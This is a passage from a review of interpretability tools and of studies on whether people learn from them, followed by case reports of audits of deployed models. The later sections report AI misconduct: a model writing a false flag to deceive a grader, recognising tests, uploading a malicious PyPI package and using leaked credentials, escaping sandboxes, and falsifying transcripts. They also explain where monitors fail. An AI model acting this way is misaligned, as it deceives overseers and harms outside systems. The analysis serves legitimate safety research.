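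Adding a weighted average of earlier activations improved guesses about a text's historical period. The combined design, which also included the reward for accurate claims, beat the standard NLA on most tests, but not on those for misleading hints and the age of blog authors.

Averaging activations can also reduce the work of reading long transcripts, but the best number of tokens to average over depends on what the auditor is looking for. Secret words appeared in the NLA's explanations mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging over more tokens diluted them. Signs of fabrication appeared throughout the invented passage, so averaging made them easier to find until the window extended beyond the passage.

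When the NLA was given 12 neighbouring activations instead of an average, its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens reached an FVE of 0.64, so copying can account for much of a good score. The copying didn't noticeably harm results on the auditing tests.

Every score improved a great deal during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, scores for secret words and injected concepts kept improving for most of the run, but scores for historical period and mathematical reasoning fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace information an auditor wants with information that helps more with reconstruction. If so, choosing the NLA version with the highest FVE could mean choosing a worse auditing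 tool.

### Unwritten steps in mathematics

When a model answers a mathematics problem immediately, any intermediate steps must happen inside it. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026) tests whether the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B reveal these steps. The test used about 900 school competition problems and read the activation just before the answer. Nobody planted the steps, but the problem and the model's answer limit what they could plausibly be.

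The descriptions rarely formed a coherent argument and often mixed relevant numbers with irrelevant ones, but some looked impressive. When Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description contained the formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2. However, Hu and Greenblatt couldn't rule out that the verbalizer had inferred roughly what the problem and answer were and made up steps to connect them. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a similar failure in which an oracle made up answers to arithmetic problems.

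Wrong answers are a stricter test, because a verbalizer that only reconstructs the problem would be unlikely to describe the model's particular mistake. Only 2 of 763 descriptions of wrong answers explained the mistake reasonably clearly. In the better case, the problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The right answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The verbalizer described Gemma as looking for the smallest pseudoprime, a composite number that passes a test for primes, and 561 is a well-known example.

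Hu and Greenblatt edited the mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with the difference between the original and edited versions, which corrected the answer. Their controls weakened this evidence for the explanation. Across 65 problems that seemed suitable for steering, Gemma corrected itself on 11 with the vector for the right problem and on 10 with a vector from another problem chosen at random. Claude Opus 4.7 also easily guessed the pseudoprime mistake without the description.

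The models and NLAs may have been too weak for this test. Gemma solved only 15% of all the problems and Llama 18%, so many of their answers may have been guesses with no steps to reveal. For Qwen, most reconstructions were further from the real activation than one fixed vector used for every problem. Much of that error was the same across problems, and correcting for it brought more than three-quarters of the reconstructions closer than the fixed vector. But Qwen's descriptions still depended little on the numbers in the problems.

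### Planted and natural content

Planting content can make it unnaturally easy to find. In an early version of their second study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models only on conversations about the secret. This biased the activations towards the word in general, and the interpretability tools worked unrealistically well. They then added ten times as many unrelated examples to the training data, and the tools became much less effective when the auditor asked for the word directly.

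*AuditBench* compares planting methods more broadly. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some targets on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained each target not to confess, either on examples of good concealment or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The table shows how much the five tools that use activations changed the agent's average success rate, compared with chat alone.

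| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Examples of concealment | Confessions also penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations demonstrating it | +0.9 points | −3.8 points |

The tools clearly helped in only one of the four conditions. This matters for the Haiku 3.5 audit because that model also learned about its biases from documents. The documents gave the NLA a ready-made concept, "reward model bias", that explained the behaviour. A goal that develops through trial and error in training may have no such description in the data, and the model may not represent it as a single concept.

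Content that develops naturally isn't always harder to find than planted content. Qwen's inferences about a writer's native language weren't planted, yet the NLA's descriptions helped reveal them. But a writer's native language may affect every sentence, whereas a step in a calculation may matter at only a few tokens. A hidden goal could resemble either, depending on how often the model acts on it. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which will best resemble the models that auditors will eventually examine.

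## Experiments with human readers

In the audits of Haiku 3.5 and the 56 Llama variants, AI agents read the explanations. To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers can show it to some participants, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups predict what the model will do. Good predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful, since Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights would also help people. But if people predict no better with an explanation than without it, they have probably learned little about the model from it.

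The main experiments of this kind took place between 2020 and 2023 and used image models.

### Choosing between two photographs

The standard task tests whether pictures of what activates a unit help people predict its activity on new images. Participants see reference images that activate the unit strongly, and often some that barely activate it. They then see two new photographs, one of each kind, and have to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

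*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this task with InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which is a common type of image model. It compared synthetic pictures from feature visualization with ordinary photographs that activate the same unit. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no reference images. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic pictures.

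Another 23 people took part in a follow-up experiment, which gave the same ranking. Experts did no better than laypeople. Whether the units were chosen at random or picked by Olah and colleagues as easy to interpret also made little difference. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs. Papers often print just one picture for each unit, so their readers may learn much less than the 82% suggests.

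The task somewhat favours photographs, because the images participants judge are photographs too. Someone might pick the right image because it has the same grassy background as the reference images, without knowing whether the unit responds to grass or to the dogs standing on it. Olah and colleagues argued for using synthetic pictures because of the risk of such coincidences.

### Predicting the effect of a change

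*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests that argument with a different task. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's activity most and the other where it reduced the activity least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, covering the head should reduce its activity more than covering the lawn.

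The researchers recruited 323 people online and assigned 50 to each of five main conditions. Participants without reference images were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they could guess that covering the main object would matter more. Those with synthetic pictures were right 67% of the time, and those with photographs or other reference images were right 66–67% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and got similar results.

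Synthetic pictures therefore helped, but they closed less than a fifth of the gap between 60% and a perfect score. They also had no clear advantage over photographs, even on a task that should have suited them. The results are averages over many units, so synthetic pictures may still be useful for some units.

### Larger and newer image models

Larger models might be easier to interpret because they have more units and so don't have to combine as many concepts in each one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the task of choosing between two photographs. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on one million to 400 million images.

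With photographs as reference images, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. None of the models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old by then, and the most recent designs seemed slightly harder. Photographs were again more helpful than synthetic pictures for every model.

Even the 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic pictures it was close to chance. Units that were easy to interpret in the original test were not always easy to interpret in the harder one.

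A person who has seen a unit's strongest examples may know very little about its ordinary behaviour, and labels scored only on top examples have the same limitation. The researchers checked whether the harder photographs belonged to a separate kind of response, which would have made the test unfair, but activity decreased smoothly, with no sign of a separate group.

Cammarata more recently found that almost all last-layer neurons in a retrained InceptionV1 are easy to interpret. The results here don't contradict his finding, because he studied different networks. But the harder version of this task would be a good test of his claim, since it measures whether other people can use an interpretation, not just whether a researcher finds one.

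### Teaching chess ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess system from DeepMind that learned only by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for ideas that strong players didn't know, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. This is the clearest test so far of whether people can learn something that researchers found inside a model. The researchers taught with example positions because describing the ideas in words would have oversimplified them.

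AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the line of play it preferred with those along lines it judged worse. They then looked for a vector with mostly zero entries whose product with the activations was higher along the preferred line at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two steps of each line give these activations:

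| | Preferred line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 5) |
| Step 2 | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 1) |

Only the first number is higher along the preferred line at both steps, so the vector (1, 0, 0), which has a single non-zero entry, separates the lines. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers looked for a vector whose product was lower along the preferred line.

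Many of these vectors could represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability:** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It had to learn more than it did from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
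- **Novelty:** They tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of activations in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters. A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, but some player may already have had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of the concepts combine known principles in unusual ways.

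In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where it would provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Without the pawn advance, the sacrifice would have lost.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

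| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

All four players improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. (The paper gives that player's gain as 6 points, which doesn't match the counts.) Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

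The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper implies. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the change for each concept is a whole number, and eight gains, three zeros and two losses with this average have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This still suggests a real improvement, but chance is a much more plausible explanation than the reported standard error would indicate.

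A more serious weakness is the lack of a control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, but think such experienced players would be less susceptible. When training the earlier version of AlphaZero, they had dealt with the same problem by comparing concept positions with random ones. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions would have provided the equivalent comparison.

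That comparison matters because the grandmasters saw only AlphaZero's moves, not the activations the researchers used to choose and group the positions. Without the control, the results don't show whether choosing positions this way helped, because the players might have learned just as much from any set of AlphaZero's best games. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept. It is promising, but it doesn't yet show that people learned the particular concepts the vectors represent.

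### Studies with language models

Few studies have measured whether people understand a language model better after reading feature labels, attribution graphs or descriptions of activations. The most closely related studies mostly measure people's opinions.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for examining SAE features in a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The tool ranks 6,144 features by how they relate to the model's predictions and errors. For example, users can look for features that are active when the model misclassifies a science article as business. Five PhD students who knew about SAEs explored the model for 30 minutes each, then gave feedback in interviews.

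The students generally liked the tool, but they often couldn't tell what a feature represented from the short excerpts it displayed. When they copied an excerpt into the tool's test box, the feature's activity could change because the rest of the article was missing. One participant said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". The researchers didn't measure whether the students' conclusions about the model were correct, so the study is evidence about what makes features hard to interpret, but not about how accurately people interpret them.

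In a larger experiment, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people without specialist knowledge each wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot based on a small Llama model. The researchers had found directions in the model's activations for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). One group, chosen at random, saw a circular chart of how far the activation at the end of their instructions extended in each direction. The other group saw only definitions of the traits.

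The chart significantly increased trust in the chatbot but didn't lead people to revise their instructions more often. Karny and colleagues also report that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. Participants made these judgements before anyone saw the chart, so the results can't show whether the chart would have improved them. The researchers also compared the judgements with the chart's scores, not with the chatbot's later behaviour.

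The chart was more reliable for some traits than others. When the researchers tested it on instructions written to express a trait at five different levels, the intended level explained 73–90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for making things up. More trust is therefore not clearly a benefit. A good chart should reduce trust in a chatbot that is likely to flatter users or invent facts, and the experiment didn't test whether this chart did.

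### When readers trust too much

There is little direct evidence on how readily people believe a fluent but false description of a language model's activations. In the BERT experiment, annotators saw patterns even in the top sentences for random directions. If people find meaning this easily without help, a confidently worded label may make them even less likely to question what they see. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's answers and hide the ways it fails.

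Some evidence of excessive trust comes from concept bottleneck models, which first estimate named concepts and then use them to make a prediction. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could see these concepts but not change them agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. They therefore agreed with at least 11 wrong predictions in every 100, or more than a third of the model's mistakes. Some may have reached the same wrong answers on their own, so this doesn't prove that the explanations misled them.

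Experts who could correct the concepts agreed with the model's initial prediction only 66% of the time, and their own answers were more accurate. This suggests that letting people test an explanation can help them judge when to rely on it. Among laypeople, correcting concepts increased agreement with the model but improved accuracy only when they used an inaccurate version of it. Seeing the concepts alone increased both agreement and accuracy.

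A concept bottleneck model's prediction depends on the concepts that people see. The risk of misplaced trust could be greater with a verbalizer, because nothing guarantees that the prediction depends on what the verbalizer describes.

### AI judges in place of people

Researchers increasingly use AI models as readers because experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They released their data partly so that others could develop automatic measures that agree with human judgement.

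In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the model GPT-5.6-Terra does the same kind of task that Borowski and colleagues gave to people. Given pictures or a written description of a feature, it predicts which of two images activates the feature more, for 5,000 pairs in each condition. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has two language models write descriptions of features and test each other's. This prevents a model from scoring well just because the descriptions are in its own style, but both readers are still language models.

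Paulo and colleagues compared AI judges' label scores with human ratings and found some agreement. But the human raters judged whether a label fitted a passage, which is much easier than using a description to understand a model.

An AI judge can also get useful information from a description that would mislead a person. Someone who read the NLA's description of the text about Jonn Hart might remember one of its false names as fact. The description would still count as a success in Lek and colleagues' classification tasks, because they don't measure what else a reader comes to believe.

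An AI judge also cannot show whether people would notice a confabulation, or how well their attention would hold up over hundreds of descriptions. CHIVE could test this directly if people replaced the AI predictors. Some would see only the transcript, others would also see the NLA's descriptions, and a control group would see descriptions from an unrelated transcript. If participants also rated their confidence in each prediction, researchers could tell whether the descriptions made them more accurate or only more certain.

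## Case reports from audits of deployed models

When a developer investigates its own model, no one has planted a problem with a known answer, so the reliability of a report depends on the checks used to support its findings. Anthropic has published several such reports, starting with its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

### Replies in Russian and a rigged calculator

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and Opus replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that the NLA's descriptions already referred to Russian before the word "vodka". When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", Opus still replied in Russian, so it must have been responding to something else as well.

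They then took five transcripts in which Opus switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the NLA's descriptions named each language. The descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual reply well before Opus wrote anything in it, and almost never named other foreign languages, so the NLA was not just mentioning languages at random. But all five transcripts ended in a switch, so they don't show whether the state predicts a switch or is also common in ordinary conversations. Transcripts with similar cues and an English reply would have shown this.

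According to the descriptions, Opus was treating the user as someone whose real first language was Russian. The researchers suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language, which could teach a model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This is the most convincing result of the audit, because the faulty examples exist whether or not every description was accurate. Retraining without them would best test whether they caused the switching. The case is weaker evidence about the NLA itself. Anthropic typically builds its NLAs from early versions of Claude models, so the verbalizer could have learned the same association from the same data. In that case, the descriptions would have pointed to the right fault even if some of their references to Russian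 came from the verbalizer.

In another case, Opus kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem although its written calculations repeatedly came to 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers before they used the NLA to investigate, so the NLA contributed less here.

Automated tests had also shown that Opus sometimes ignored surprising output from a tool. In one test, the user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

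An auditor would want to know whether Opus hid the discrepancy on purpose. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that Opus registered the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

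An attribution graph supported the first half of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Opus drew on both results when it answered, but more on its own. The graph does not show whether Opus planned to deceive. The claim that it did not is the least supported part of the account, because it rests on the absence of such a plan from the NLA's descriptions of earlier tokens, and an NLA can leave out a great deal.

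### A false flag in a script

A case from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, looks more like deliberate deception. During a training task, the model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions included reasoning about a grader and characterized the line as a trick to mislead it. The model's written output contained no such reasoning.

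The script shows that Mythos Preview broke the rule and denied it, but the motive comes from the NLA's description and needs checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this case with an experiment on odd and even numbers, in which changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description changed Opus 4.6's answers. Because that experiment used a different model and a toy task, it supports the method more than it supports the claim about Mythos Preview's motive. A direct test would be to edit the grader out of the description, steer Mythos Preview with the difference between the original and edited versions, and see whether the false line disappears.

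Outside readers have had to rely on Anthropic's account. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, mentions a training episode, perhaps the same one, in which the model "reasoned internally" about hiding its actions from a grader. It also repeats Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. The report interprets Anthropic's documentation, so it isn't independent evidence. Its wording also shows how easily people can restate an NLA's description as a fact about what a model was thinking.

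### Whether a model suspects a test

Developers test models on the assumption that they will behave the same way in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and it may not mention that it has noticed. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. The test is whether the model will blackmail him. Opus 4.6 didn't. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

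To measure this more systematically, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, excluding tool calls, and used the NLA to describe the activation at each one. A grading model then judged whether each description indicated that the model was aware of being tested. If at least one of the 50 did, the transcript was counted as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

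The hard part was separating references to a test from descriptions of the task. These are some of the excerpts they published:

| Evaluation | Counted as awareness | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | "this is a safety evaluation context" | A 2024-era assistant "reasoning through tool availability and dataset access" |
| SWE-bench (programming) | "Consistent with swebench task format" | "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" |
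| GPQA (science questions) | "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" | "Indian chemistry exam format" |

The one-in-50 rule makes the measure very sensitive. Suppose that each description has the same small chance p of a positive grade, independently of the others. The share of transcripts that count as aware is then

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This comes to 5% if p is 0.1% and 39% if p is 1%. A rare state, or a rare mistake by the grading model, can therefore produce a high figure.

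For comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the measure to ordinary use, including 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff working with the company's coding tool, Claude Code. Two of these, or 4%, counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions reflected the subject of the conversation. They treat 4% as an approximate noise floor.

They then examined 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of them, and on seven of those ten Opus never mentioned a test in writing. Written awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. However, an evaluation that scores only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use, because two positives in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%.

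On the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than Opus expressed in writing. They didn't show it even at tokens right next to passages in which Opus mentioned a test. The gap therefore can't be explained only by sampling, although 50 random positions in a response of thousands of tokens could easily miss a short passage. This is a serious failure for a detection tool, because the NLA missed awareness that Opus had put in writing. A lack of awareness in the NLA's descriptions is therefore not a reliable sign that a model doesn't suspect a test.

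Nobody can directly observe what a model believes about its situation, so the researchers looked for changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measure changed as expected.

| Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with ordinary use | Higher on many of the evaluations |
| Steer towards or away from the idea of being tested, on six evaluations | Rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering on all six |
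| Rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic | Equal or lower on all eleven, with several differences within the margin of error |

The researchers computed the steering vectors as the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. They added this difference at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads. Positive steering therefore puts the idea of a test into the activation, and the idea appears in the NLA's output. This shows that the NLA can detect the idea, as it can other injected concepts, but not that Opus had the idea without steering. Negative steering is more informative. In three alignment evaluations from the original audit, stronger negative steering steadily reduced both the NLA's measure and the written mentions of a test, which suggests that the two have something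 in common.

The rewritten prompts avoid this circularity. One original prompt was a chemistry question with four lettered answers. In the new version, someone has just made a compound in the lab and wants help working out which of four compounds it is. The rewriting removed a reason to suspect a test, but it also removed the exam format.

Šekrst and Geld base their objection on this kind of overlap. They accept that some state distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use. But a state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way to all three manipulations, even if the model had no belief about being tested. The published excerpts strengthen this objection. "Consistent with swebench task format" counts as awareness, but a model can recognise a well-known type of problem without concluding that it is being tested, just as a tutor can recognise an old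 exam question that a student brings in.

Researchers could separate the effect of a test-like format from a belief about being tested by studying real users who paste in benchmark questions, and evaluations in everyday language that contain one clear clue that they are tests. If the measure followed the format, Šekrst and Geld would be right about what it detects. If it followed the clue, there would be much stronger evidence that Opus believes it is being tested. Until someone runs this experiment, the safest description is that the NLA detects that Opus represents something test-like about its input.

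Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure isn't calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that Opus believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they call the one-in-50 rule arbitrary. They recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions. They acknowledge that linear probes might also work, as might asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the NLA to asking because the question could lead the model to draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, and because a deceptive model might lie. The first reason depends on the assumption that a verbalizer adds few conclusions of its own, which they call speculation.

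### What Claude Mythos 5 took for real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

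Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this, but it now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements. For the later assessment, it compared those statements with the model's internal state, using NLAs and a second tool, the template lens (T-lens). The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

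The T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real one.

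Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a different explanation for these 44 cases. The researchers showed each tool output to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. The original model had clearly made that judgment at only 1% of its actions. The verbalizer is also a language model, and it receives one activation instead of the long transcript in which Mythos 5 kept calling everything simulated. If the activation contains the details of a Stripe page, the verbalizer may itself infer from them that the page is real. Running the same NLA on simulated exercises with equally realistic pages would show how often this happens.

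Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask Mythos 5 about its situation. In 2,430 answers, the model described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. For 103 of these (4%), the NLA's descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted only if at least ten tokens were described this way in at least three of five NLA runs. This guards against a single stray description, but not against a mistake that the verbalizer makes consistently. Anthropic offers the harmless interpretation that the model was writing an argument for continuing and the NLA described that text.

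An unreleased research model from another of the incidents provided a partial control. In 210 answers it said that it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on with its task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of these answers showed the same signs of rationalisation. Answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped showed no reliable signs, but they also contain no argument for continuing, so the control doesn't exclude the harmless interpretation. The comparison also means little unless there were many more than 15 such answers, because at a rate of about 5%, a group of 15 would show no signs about half the time.

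Experiments on the model's behaviour gave better evidence. The researchers added signs that the system was real, then reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the PyPI plan. It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but went on acting outside the exercise about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a message said outright that the host was on the public internet. It was also twice as likely to admit possible harm when the question came with a promise that the operators wouldn't read the answer (27% against 13%).

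Anthropic says the internal evidence is inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't reflect its internal state. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This caution is right, because the NLA results could hardly support the finding of biased reasoning without the experiments, which would support it even if the NLA results turned out to be worthless.

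### From investigations to monitoring

The incidents also gave Anthropic a reason to want monitors that don't depend on a model's own words. One of its existing monitors, a language model that reads transcripts, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning solved much of the problem in this case, without reading activations, but it didn't help with the unreleased research model, whose actions alone didn't trigger the monitor.

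In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. For years, the team had mainly aimed to explain completely how a network works by dividing it into readable components and describing how they interact. That has proved difficult, while translating internal states into text has been more manageable. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

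Lindsey also gives reasons about the models themselves. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Investigators of real incidents also repeatedly need to know what a model was representing when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, whose team had moved a year earlier from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

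Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. NLAs are too slow to run on every token of a busy system, and a monitor that samples positions can miss a short passage, as the blackmail test showed. A monitor with the same 4% noise floor as in the evaluation-awareness results would also raise 40,000 false alarms per million harmless transcripts. These tools are therefore better suited to choosing which transcripts to examine more closely than to deciding what a model intended.

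### Who writes the reports

Other developers have published much less of this kind. In July 2026, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In a personal blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) notes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's own report.

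The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had looked into ways of altering them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful falsifications. Evidence from activations would have been valuable here, but METR couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Someone at OpenAI may have examined the model's internal state at some point, but the public reports on this incident add no evidence on whether such methods work.

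Anthropic's NLA case studies don't report how often the tool misled investigators. Lindsey and colleagues did estimate a success rate for attribution graphs, which gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without a similar estimate for the NLA, readers can't tell whether it gave a good lead in 5 of 100 investigations or in 50, because either rate could produce enough successes to fill a paper, and failed leads rarely get written up.

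Anthropic also chose the cases, built the tools, ran most of the checks and has a commercial interest in how its models appear. Even so, the September assessment is more critical of Claude than the July report was. Outsiders can't repeat the most persuasive check, the search for faulty training data, because only Anthropic has the data. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Investigators using the NLA could also record each lead before checking it and publish the whole list, including the leads that turned out to be wrong.
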